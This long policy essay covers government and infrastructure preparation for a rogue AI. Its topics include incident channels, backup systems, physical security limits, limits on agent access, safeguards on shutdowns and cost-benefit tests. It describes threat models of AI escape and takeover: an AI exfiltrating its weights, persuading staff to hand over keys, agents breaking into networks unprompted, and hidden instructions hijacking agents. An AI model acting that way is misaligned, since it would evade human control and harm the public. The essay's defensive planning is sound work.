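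The day after the meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary advice on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of AI. This is the most practical product so far, but TechRadar's contributor says it has gaps. It is mainly for organisations that train or test powerful agents, so it offers little to organisations that agents break into. It also leaves out of its control incidents any case where an attacker takes over an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. His company sells security services to potential victims, so he has a commercial interest in this criticism, but the Medicare case supports it.

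The Justice Department added its own task force on 5 November. It targets foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), so it deals more with hostile use of AI than with an AI that has escaped.

By December, the force had divided up the work, but its recommendations were not due until about the start of February 2027. Clayton had said the first meeting set out a path for carrying out the accord, but the signatories were still free to withdraw.

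Only Congress can make such commitments durable, and Representative Lori Trahan has criticised the force for lacking a strategy with congressional authorisation. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, who wants stronger regulation, sees signs that large majorities in both parties might support mandatory incident reporting and "kill switches" after the November 2026 elections. But Wiblin notes that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives. The Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House, so they would need many Republican votes.

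### The channel between the United States and China

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. They signed no formal AI agreement at that summit (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The channel is meant for misunderstandings that could start a war. If an American company's AI agents accidentally got into a Chinese power grid, Washington would need a way to tell Beijing quickly and convince it that the intrusion was an accident.

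The agreement left the practical details open. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end. A stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in and a market crash might each count as an incident.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a planned US-China channel would carry rapid warnings about serious AI incidents (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Trump and Xi planned to discuss the channel at a summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November.

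A separate military working group on crisis communication between the US and China met for the first time in Washington on 2 and 3 November, but the American side gave no details of specific agreements, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Beijing had suspended a hotline in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan, according to the same report. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have rarely used it since. A government can thus stop answering when a channel is most useful. Regular test messages between technical staff might be easier to keep going than calls between leaders, and would reveal a broken link before a crisis.

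### Backup systems

Gruetzemacher gives an unusual reason to invest in backups. Leaders will hesitate to shut down a network if people would go hungry as a result, so a country that can cope without the network is more likely to act in time. He adds that backups could deter an AI that plans ahead, because they would make the threat of a shutdown more believable.

A simple formula shows how long a stock lasts. If it holds enough for S days of normal use, and deliveries still meet a share r of demand, it will last D days:

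D = S / (1 − r)

A hospital with four days of fuel can run its generators for four days if deliveries stop, eight if half arrive and 16 if three quarters do. A government can safely keep a network off only until the first essential service runs out of supplies.

An electricity company must be able to restart its grid after a total shutdown, which requires some power stations that can start without outside electricity. By the end of 2026, Britain's grid operator must be able to restore 60 per cent of demand in every region within 24 hours and all of it within five days.

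Staff also need to know how to run equipment without its software. When ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in March 2019, some plants switched to manual work and paper orders, and a few retired workers came back to help. A water company could prepare by keeping printed pump settings on site and having staff run each plant by hand for a day every year. This training becomes harder to arrange once the people who remember the old methods have left.

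**Communications.** Emergency staff need a link that does not depend on the network they are repairing. When the Canadian company Rogers lost its mobile and internet services on 8 July 2022, its engineers struggled to contact one another because their phones used the same network. The failure also stopped debit card payments across Canada. Shortwave radio can carry short messages over long distances without the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's CATALINK project aims to give governments a way to contact one another that can survive a crisis.

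**Financial records.** Many American banks take part in Sheltered Harbor, an industry scheme in which each bank saves an encrypted copy of its customers' account data every night. The copy is stored in a vault separate from the bank's network, where nobody can alter it. If a rogue AI falsified balances, the bank could restore the last accurate copy and re-enter later payments. It would need to keep many dated copies, because the tampering might go unnoticed for weeks.

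Customers also need a way to pay while banks are offline. Sweden's central bank set a target of July 2026 for letting people buy essentials such as food and medicine by card during a network failure. The shop stores the payment and sends it later, so someone bears the loss if the customer's account is empty.

**Food and medicine.** Finland keeps enough grain in emergency storage to feed its population for at least six months, and requires drug companies and hospitals to hold several months' supply of important medicines. Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest gap for most countries to close, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He is less sure about medicine and energy, and notes that cold regions would be especially vulnerable to losing natural gas in winter.

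Households can also help. In 2025 the European Commission advised people to keep enough supplies for at least 72 hours. Jackson sees a role for individuals, companies and local governments as well as national ones, and draws on experience with civil defence and with preparing for terrorism after 2001.

### Security by physical limits

Backups reduce the damage from an attack. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that some defences could also hold against an AI far more intelligent than people, if those defences rely on limits that intelligence cannot remove. A superintelligence would still have to obey physics and could not extract information that a message does not contain.

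The two RAND researchers use the ordinary method of security engineers. They start with primitives, basic building blocks that rest on mathematics or physics. Protocols define how the primitives work together, and practices keep the protocols usable by people. A threat model defines exactly what the attacker can do.

In one illustration, Alice and Bob exchange a message that an AI called AIvan tries to intercept. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob move their secret keys offline, shield the room against radio signals and adopt encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Their last resort is a one-time pad, a list of truly random numbers that only the sender and receiver have.

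If the message is the digit 4 and the next number on the pad is 7, the sender adds them and sends the last digit of the total, 1. The receiver subtracts 7, adds 10 because the result is negative, and gets 4. An AI that intercepts the 1 learns nothing about the message, however much computing power it has, because each of the ten possible message digits would produce a 1 with a different pad number, and all pad numbers are equally likely.

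A one-time pad must be as long as all the messages it protects combined, and people must deliver it safely and never reuse it. It also does not prevent tampering. If the AI changed the 1 to a 2, the receiver would read 5 without noticing the change, so an emergency order would need separate proof that it was genuine.

A physically slow connection can also make it impractical to copy out a model's weights. At 9,600 bits a second, copying the 119-gigabyte model from the Palisade tests would take more than three years. The connection would not block harmful commands, however, because a command of 1,000 characters would pass in under a second.

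People are the weak point in any such system, because an AI might persuade someone to hand over the pad. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and may expose the AI, and they suggest requiring several people to act together. If an AI had a 10 per cent chance of persuading each of three people, independently, it would have a 0.1 per cent chance of persuading all three. Over 100 separate attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once would rise to about 10 per cent, but a report from anyone it approached could expose it.

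Vermeer and Heitzenrater hope to make attacks slower, more expensive and easier to detect, which would give people time to respond. They do not claim that any defence is perfect.

### Limiting what AI can reach

Stix and colleagues propose that, before installing an AI, an organisation should review where it will work, what it can reach and what it is allowed to do. The organisation can do this without knowing how capable the AI is.

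A water company could apply this to an AI that forecasts demand. It would first recognise that a waterworks is a high-stakes setting and trace how an error might spread, for example from the pumps to hospitals. It would then check whether the AI needs each connection. A forecasting tool has to read flow data but does not need to control the pumps. If the company later wants the AI to adjust the pumps, it should list every action the new connection makes possible and allow only the few the task needs, such as small changes in speed.

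The method is cheap compared with rebuilding infrastructure, but it depends on managers refusing convenient shortcuts. In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte that Jackson cites, only one in five companies using AI said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. These limits also cannot stop a hostile AI from breaking in, although fewer connections would leave it fewer ways to reach the pumps.

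Stix and colleagues expect society to remain somewhat vulnerable to AI. They want governments and companies to work indefinitely to keep that vulnerability from leading to a loss of control. This would require testing before release, close monitoring and emergency plans that are easy to put into effect.

### Whether hardening can keep up

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND paper, objects that people have already defeated many of these safeguards. In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that had damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control systems had no internet connection. If human attackers could reach those systems, a superintelligence probably could too.

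Another problem is that Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect engineers to re-evaluate their defences repeatedly, which could take years, and AI may improve faster than that. There is also far too much to protect. The commentary mentions nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, food, water, power plants and self-driving cars, and adds that an AI might invent weapons nobody has prepared for. Gruetzemacher's own plan has a similar weakness. He wants experts to list every assumption that must hold for people to be able to regain control, but he does not know which organisation could do this.

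These objections are strong against trying to make a whole society safe from superintelligence, but weaker for scenarios in which an AI is a good hacker with ordinary human limits on what it knows and can reach. A lock that a superintelligence could open may still stop such an AI, or delay it until someone notices. Governments could also protect systems in stages, starting with the controls that would do the most damage if misused, such as those for large transformers and water treatment, and the switches they would need in an emergency.

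According to the commentary, hardening might still work against some kinds of threat, and it has a large advantage. Good defences would work against an AI from any source, including a hostile state or a careless company, whereas training one company's model to behave well doesn't protect anyone from another company's model.

### Abuse and false alarms

A leader with the power to shut down networks could use it against opponents, as Egypt's government did in 2011. Democracies have also kept such measures in place for too long. In August 2019 India cut communications in Kashmir when it removed the region's autonomy, and it did not fully restore fast mobile internet until February 2021. India's Supreme Court ruled in January 2020 that indefinite internet suspensions were unlawful and that the government had to publish its orders. Later rules limited each order to 15 days, but officials could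 issue another when it ran out.

National emergencies can also be hard to end in the United States. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in November 1979 every year for more than four decades. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act has stricter limits. Emergency regulations end within seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even if it does, although ministers can make new ones. All such regulations must be proportionate to the emergency and cannot ban strikes. Australian ministers can authorise their cyber agency to step in only if less drastic measures would not work and the prime minister and defence minister both agree. Each authorisation lasts at most 20 days.

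A law for AI emergencies could combine these limits. It could require the government to show its evidence to a court or a committee that includes the opposition within a few days of a shutdown, in private if necessary. Gruetzemacher adds that a government has not recovered well if it restores services but leaves power more concentrated than before. These safeguards depend on courts and parliaments being able to meet and on the government obeying them, so the authorities should also plan how those institutions would work during a network shutdown.

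False alarms need a different safeguard, because an honest government can make a mistake and a rogue AI could fabricate evidence to cause one. Automatic stops are best for measures that people can reverse quickly. Suppose a system wrongly pauses one company's agents ten times a year, at a cost of $1 million each time, or $10 million in total. A mistaken national shutdown costing $250 billion would be 25,000 times as expensive as those ten pauses combined.

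Before a shutdown on that scale, officials could demand evidence from at least two organisations whose records do not depend on each other, and isolate suspect machines first. These checks take time, but a plan can shorten the delay by naming the people who will do the checking and keeping them on call.

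## Whether planning is worth its cost

Planning for a rogue AI costs money and occupies skilled people, and the disaster may never come. The argument for planning anyway has five premises:

1. The harm could be very large.
2. Its probability is uncertain but not negligible.
3. Useful responses take years to build.
4. A crisis would leave no time to build them.
5. Much of the preparation would also help against ordinary threats.

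In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) borrow their approach from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats whose form and timing they cannot predict. They argue that a threat to national security only has to be plausible to deserve a plan. They list five assumptions about AI, including that it could greatly speed up AI research and that developers may be unable to control an agent's goals. They think the risks are worth preparing for if even some of these are true. They also warn that scientists may not agree about the assumptions until an emergency is dangerously close.

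Chorev and Predd think that leaders need to be ready to adapt whether they expect much or little from AI, and that some steps that seem unnecessary today will look obvious in hindsight. CNAS shares the third premise, rejecting a wait-and-see approach to many AI risks because safeguards take time to develop. Jackson supports the fifth premise by pointing out that many measures the United States took after the 11 September 2001 attacks proved useful against threats unrelated to terrorism.

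The second premise is the hardest to defend, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability. Calling a threat "plausible" does not settle how much to spend on it, because a government could list dozens of plausible disasters and could not afford to prepare fully for them all.

The fourth premise is only partly true. Hugging Face's investigators, for example, switched to another AI model when commercial ones refused to help. People can often improvise with software, but they cannot improvise a large power transformer or a trained crew.

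### A simple cost test

A plan is worth its cost if:

p × L × r > C

Here p is the yearly probability of the disaster, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of that loss the plan would avert, and C is the plan's yearly cost. Suppose p is 0.1 per cent, or about 1 per cent over ten years. Suppose also that L is $5 trillion, slightly more than the cost of the 180-day halt in the earlier example, and that r is 10 per cent. The plan is then worth up to 0.001 × $5 trillion × 0.1, or $500 million a year, which is less than 0.002 per cent of American output.

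The answer changes enormously with the inputs. The table keeps the loss at $5 trillion and varies p and r a hundredfold each.

| Yearly probability | Plan averts 1% of the loss | Plan averts 10% | Plan averts all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01%** | $5 million | $50 million | $500 million |
| **0.1%** | $50 million | $500 million | $5 billion |
| **1%** | $500 million | $5 billion | $50 billion |

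The largest figure is 10,000 times the smallest. No real plan would avert the whole loss, as the last column assumes, but even without that column the range is a thousandfold. An official who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing inputs that nobody could prove wrong.

People argue mostly about p, but r matters just as much. It should include only the losses a plan would avert beyond those people would avert by improvising. If improvisation would avert 8 per cent of the loss and a plan would raise that to 10 per cent, r is 2 per cent and the plan is worth $100 million a year, not $500 million. It is also easier to investigate r than p, because staff can time how long they take to isolate a data centre or restore a bank's records.

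The $5 trillion loss excludes deaths, which would make up most of the cost of a war. American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so a war that killed 10 million people would count as a loss of $100 trillion. Even if p were 0.01 per cent and r were 1 per cent, a plan would be worth $100 million a year.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses the same value of life in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* He calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death would be worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. Spread over two decades, that sum could justify spending 5 per cent of output every year. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of around 0.3 per cent.

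Stanford GSB (2026) reports that optimal spending in Jones's model is at least 1 per cent of American output, or more than $310 billion a year, and over 20 per cent in some scenarios. But it is zero in some cases where the risk is low and the available methods do little to reduce it, so his result is as sensitive to its assumptions as the one in the table. His figures are also for preventing extinction, so they do not show that a government should spend hundreds of billions on emergency plans for an economic collapse, which most people would survive.

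Officials can avoid guessing p by running the test backwards:

break-even probability = C / (L × r)

A plan that costs $100 million a year and averts 10 per cent of a $5 trillion loss breaks even if the chance of that loss is 1 in 5,000 a year. If the plan averts only 1 per cent, it breaks even at 1 in 500. Officials then only have to decide whether the real chance is above or below the break-even figure. In *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, a RAND report, Jackson and Frelinger (2025) likewise ask what must be true for the benefits of different measures to justify their costs.

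### Choosing without a single estimate

Robust decision-making is a method for problems where experts cannot agree on the probabilities. Robert Lempert and other RAND researchers developed it for long-term questions such as climate policy. Analysts describe many possible futures, work out how each option would perform in each, and look for the conditions in which an option fails badly. They favour an option that does tolerably well in most futures over one that is best only if a particular forecast comes true.

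Planners can compare options by regret, which is how much more an option costs in a given future than the best option would have. The table uses invented figures for the cost of preparing plus the damage that still occurs, in billions of dollars over ten years.

| Option | Ordinary outages only | Rogue AI in a few networks | Rogue AI worldwide | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 20 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
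| **Modest preparation** | 22 | 510 | 4,510 | 510 |
| **Sweeping programme** | 1,010 | 1,400 | 4,000 | 990 |

Waiting is cheapest in the first future, where no rogue AI appears, and the sweeping programme is cheapest in the third, where one spreads worldwide. Modest preparation has the smallest worst-case regret, because it is the best option in the second future and costs only $2 billion more than waiting in the first. This result doesn't depend on how likely each future is.

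Analysts still have to judge which futures to include. If they added one in which only the sweeping programme prevented a loss of $100 trillion, that programme would rank first, however unlikely that future was. They therefore have to defend each future they include, and should check whether removing it would change the decision.

Others recommend a similar approach without the arithmetic. In a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman advise policymakers to choose a base case and then stress-test their policies against more dangerous futures, according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP. The workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments prepare for a full range of futures, including one in which developers build a superintelligence within five years.

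The simplest way to avoid depending on p is to choose measures that are useful anyway. If a measure also saves B dollars a year in ordinary emergencies, the test becomes:

p × L × r + B > C

Suppose that backup communications cost $400 million a year and save $300 million a year in storms and technical failures. They are then worth funding if their protection against a rogue AI is worth at least $100 million a year. If the ordinary savings reach $400 million, the measure pays for itself even if p, the probability of a rogue AI catastrophe, is zero, which makes it a no-regret measure in the strictest sense.

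*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six types of national AI strategy and suggests starting with several no-regret steps. Few measures are completely free of regret, since they take money and staff that could be used for something else. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* uses a more modest label. It proposes greater transparency, among other measures, because much of the best information about AI progress stays inside companies.

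### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

Even a tiny chance of a loss can justify almost any expense if the loss is large enough. Someone could claim that there is a one-in-a-billion chance of losing $1 quintillion (a million trillion dollars), which is an expected loss of $1 billion, and nobody could prove the claim wrong. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a mugger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward.

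Modest planning can be justified without such extreme numbers. Governments already prepare for disasters with a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent or less, and the Netherlands designed some of its sea defences for a storm expected only once in 10,000 years. Dutch engineers could estimate that chance from records of past storms, but there are no records of rogue AI attacks on whole countries. The evidence for the threat is the early steps that people have already seen, such as agents breaking into companies without instructions. These steps make the threat much more credible than the mugger's promise, but they don't provide enough information to estimate the probability of such an attack.

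The objection holds against drastic measures that only an extreme scenario could justify. Such measures can themselves cause a disaster, and planners who count improbable benefits have to count improbable harms too. CNAS, which supports more preparation, still warns against policies based solely on speculative fears.

### Plans that only reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argues that organisations often write plans for disasters they have no idea how to handle, mainly to persuade the public that they are in control. He calls these "fantasy documents". His examples include American plans to evacuate cities before a nuclear war and the oil industry's plans for a huge spill in Alaska.

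Alyeska, the company responsible for the first response when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989, had planned to get equipment to the scene of a spill within about five hours. It took more than twelve, partly because the barge that carried the equipment was out of service.

Clarke's criticism applies to plans for rogue AI. Nobody has removed an AI from computers around the world, so a document that promised to do this would be a fantasy. A useful plan makes claims that a drill could prove false, for example that staff can isolate a particular data centre within 20 minutes at three in the morning. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular drills and want governments to revise their plans when a drill exposes a weakness.

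That last step often failed in the years before the Covid-19 pandemic. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second among 195 countries for preparedness. Both then suffered very heavy losses. Cygnus, a British exercise in 2016, had shown that the country's plans could not meet the demands of a severe pandemic. Crimson Contagion, an American exercise in 2019, had revealed confusion about which agency was in charge. Neither government fixed all the problems in time. Britain had also planned mainly for influenza, and its official Covid-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

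Other preparation worked well. After an outbreak of another coronavirus disease, MERS, in 2015, South Korea changed its law so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. They approved the first Covid-19 test on 4 February 2020, about two weeks after the country's first case. Earlier research on MERS also helped scientists design vaccines within days of seeing the new virus's genetic sequence. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues found in 2023 that, after adjusting for age and uncounted deaths, countries with better scores on the preparedness index did have fewer excess deaths, though the United States was a striking exception.

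South Korea's law and the vaccine research were useful because they did not depend on predicting the exact virus. People planning for a rogue AI could likewise prioritise being able to isolate networks and restore records over writing a detailed script for one kind of attack. They would also need a budget to fix faults found in the exercises.

People still disagree about whether the Year 2000 computer problem was ever likely to cause a disaster. Many programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs worldwide, and very little went wrong on 1 January. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and South Korea did much less and also had few problems.

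Defenders of the repairs reply that late starters benefited from software that others had already fixed. The fault was certainly real. In England, a computer that still had the fault miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a Down's syndrome screening test. But this does not show that all the spending on repairs was worthwhile, and nobody can know for sure what would have happened without them.

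Successful planning for a rogue AI may look as wasteful as the Y2K repairs did. Planners could reduce this problem by recording the weaknesses they found and the harm those weaknesses could have caused. The comparison is limited because engineers in 1999 knew both the fault and the deadline, and the fault did not adapt to their repairs. Their experience is good evidence that many organisations can fix a shared problem in time, but it is little guide to how they would cope with an opponent.

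### Prevention and present harms

Preventing a rogue AI would be much better than cleaning up after one, so critics can argue that the money should go to safety research and stricter rules for developers instead. Prevention makes a plan less valuable, but rarely worthless. If prevention halved p in the first example to 0.05 per cent, the plan would still be worth up to $250 million a year.

Prevention also has limits. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, describe the effectiveness of legal and policy measures as uncertain. Restricting access to dangerous AI gets harder over time, because once one developer has demonstrated an ability, others can reproduce it at falling cost. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) models how these falling costs steadily give more people and groups a reason to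 acquire dangerous AI. It therefore makes sense to fund both prevention and planning.

Another version of the objection is that AI and ordinary criminals already harm people, for example through fraud and attacks on hospitals. Planning for a rogue AI conflicts less with addressing these harms when the same measure helps with both, as when a hospital prepares to work without its network. But few people understand both AI and security well, and an expert who spends a year planning for a superintelligence can't spend that year securing hospitals. This shortage favours measures that protect against both criminals and a rogue AI over those that only protect against a rogue AI.

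Companies may not pay for enough of these measures on their own. Jackson describes a weakest-link problem that researchers noticed after 2001. A company hesitates to invest in protection if it is connected to others that have not done so, because an attack could still reach it through them. He suggests that companies act together or that governments take the lead. Public money could therefore achieve more if spent on the weak links, such as small suppliers and local water companies, than on large banks that already have strong reasons to protect themselves.

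### Rivalry and recklessness

Preparing for a rogue AI could make rival states more hostile. If the United States practised shutting down foreign data centres, China might see this as preparation for an attack. Backup power and copies of bank records are less threatening because they cannot damage anyone else's computers. As Jackson notes, most such measures also work without identifying who or what is behind an attack.

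Resilience can still encourage a race. Jackson describes it as a competitive advantage, because a country that gets advanced AI later could overtake the leader if it suffers slightly less damage from AI incidents. For example, if each country gains $100 billion a year from AI and incidents cost the leader $102 billion, the leader loses $2 billion a year, while a rival whose costs are 5 per cent lower gains about $3 billion. Jackson also writes that resilience measures would help countries race towards more advanced AI by hedging against the risks. A government that felt well protected might allow its companies to take more chances.

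A related complaint is that planning excuses reckless development. A developer could point to the emergency plan when critics asked why it was releasing a dangerous model. Economists call the general problem moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when someone else will bear the loss. It could become serious if governments promised to pay for AI disasters. After the attacks of September 2001, many American insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share the largest losses. A similar promise to AI companies would give them less reason to be careful, unless they had to meet safety standards and pay a large part of the cost first.

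Abandoning the plans would probably not make developers careful, since they took risks for years when governments had hardly any plans. It would also leave the public unprotected against AI from hostile states. Governments can limit the moral hazard by publishing what their plans cannot do, especially against an AI that has spread worldwide, so that nobody treats an emergency plan as permission to take risks.

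### Which measures are worth the money

Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical about superintelligence, but in *AI as Normal Technology* they recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They warn that drastic interventions based on the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. People who disagree about the threat can therefore agree on much of the preparation.

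The table sorts the main measures by what they cost if no rogue AI appears, whether they help with anything else, and whether people could build them after a warning.

| Verdict | Measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Do now** | Rehearsed shutdowns of single data centres and networks | They also help against ordinary hackers, and they work best before an AI has spread. |
| **Do now** | Offline bank records, manual controls and backup communications | They pay off in storms, faults and criminal attacks. |
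| **Do now** | Limits on what AI agents can reach | They are cheap and prevent everyday accidents. |
| **Do now** | Incident reporting and government contact with developers | Officials cannot respond to something they have not heard about. |
| **Design only** | Separation of a national network | It could block an attack from abroad, but a ready-made switch invites abuse. |
| **Design only** | Automatic shutdowns across whole sectors | A false alarm could cost more than many real incidents. |
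| **Design only** | AI chips that need a licence to run | They could help, but only with better protection against tampering and wide international agreement. |
| **Design only** | AI tools that hunt other AIs | Researchers have not shown how to keep such a tool under control. |
| **Do not pursue** | Nuclear pulses against computers | They could start a nuclear war and might miss the AI. |
| **Do not pursue** | A worldwide internet off switch | It would do enormous harm and leave the AI's copies in place. |
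| **Do not pursue** | Public threats to sabotage a rival's AI | A rival could blame any accident on the state that made the threat. |

Some of the measures to take now need more work than the table suggests. Jackson points out that many customers' AI systems may share one data centre, and its operator may struggle to tell which one is causing trouble. If operators could identify and stop a single customer's AI, they would not have to cut off hospitals and shops that use the same data centre. He also notes that firefighters may have clear authority to cut the power to a burning building, but cutting it to a data centre that runs a dangerous agent would be far more complicated. Local officials and data centre owners could settle in advance, at little cost, who has that authority.

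Contact with developers could also be inexpensive. Wasil and colleagues propose regular government interviews with employees of AI companies and a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency. In one of their scenarios, employees notice the danger but do not know whom to call. Wasil and colleagues also want the government to place auditors inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear power stations.

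Designing a measure without building it saves time later. Long before anyone installs a switch, engineers can map the connections a country would have to cut. The designs would need regular updates, since networks change. Governments should also decide beforehand what would justify building the measure, for example an AI that survives for weeks in networks that a competent security team is trying to clear. Without such a rule, they might build too early out of fear, or keep postponing the decision until a crisis.
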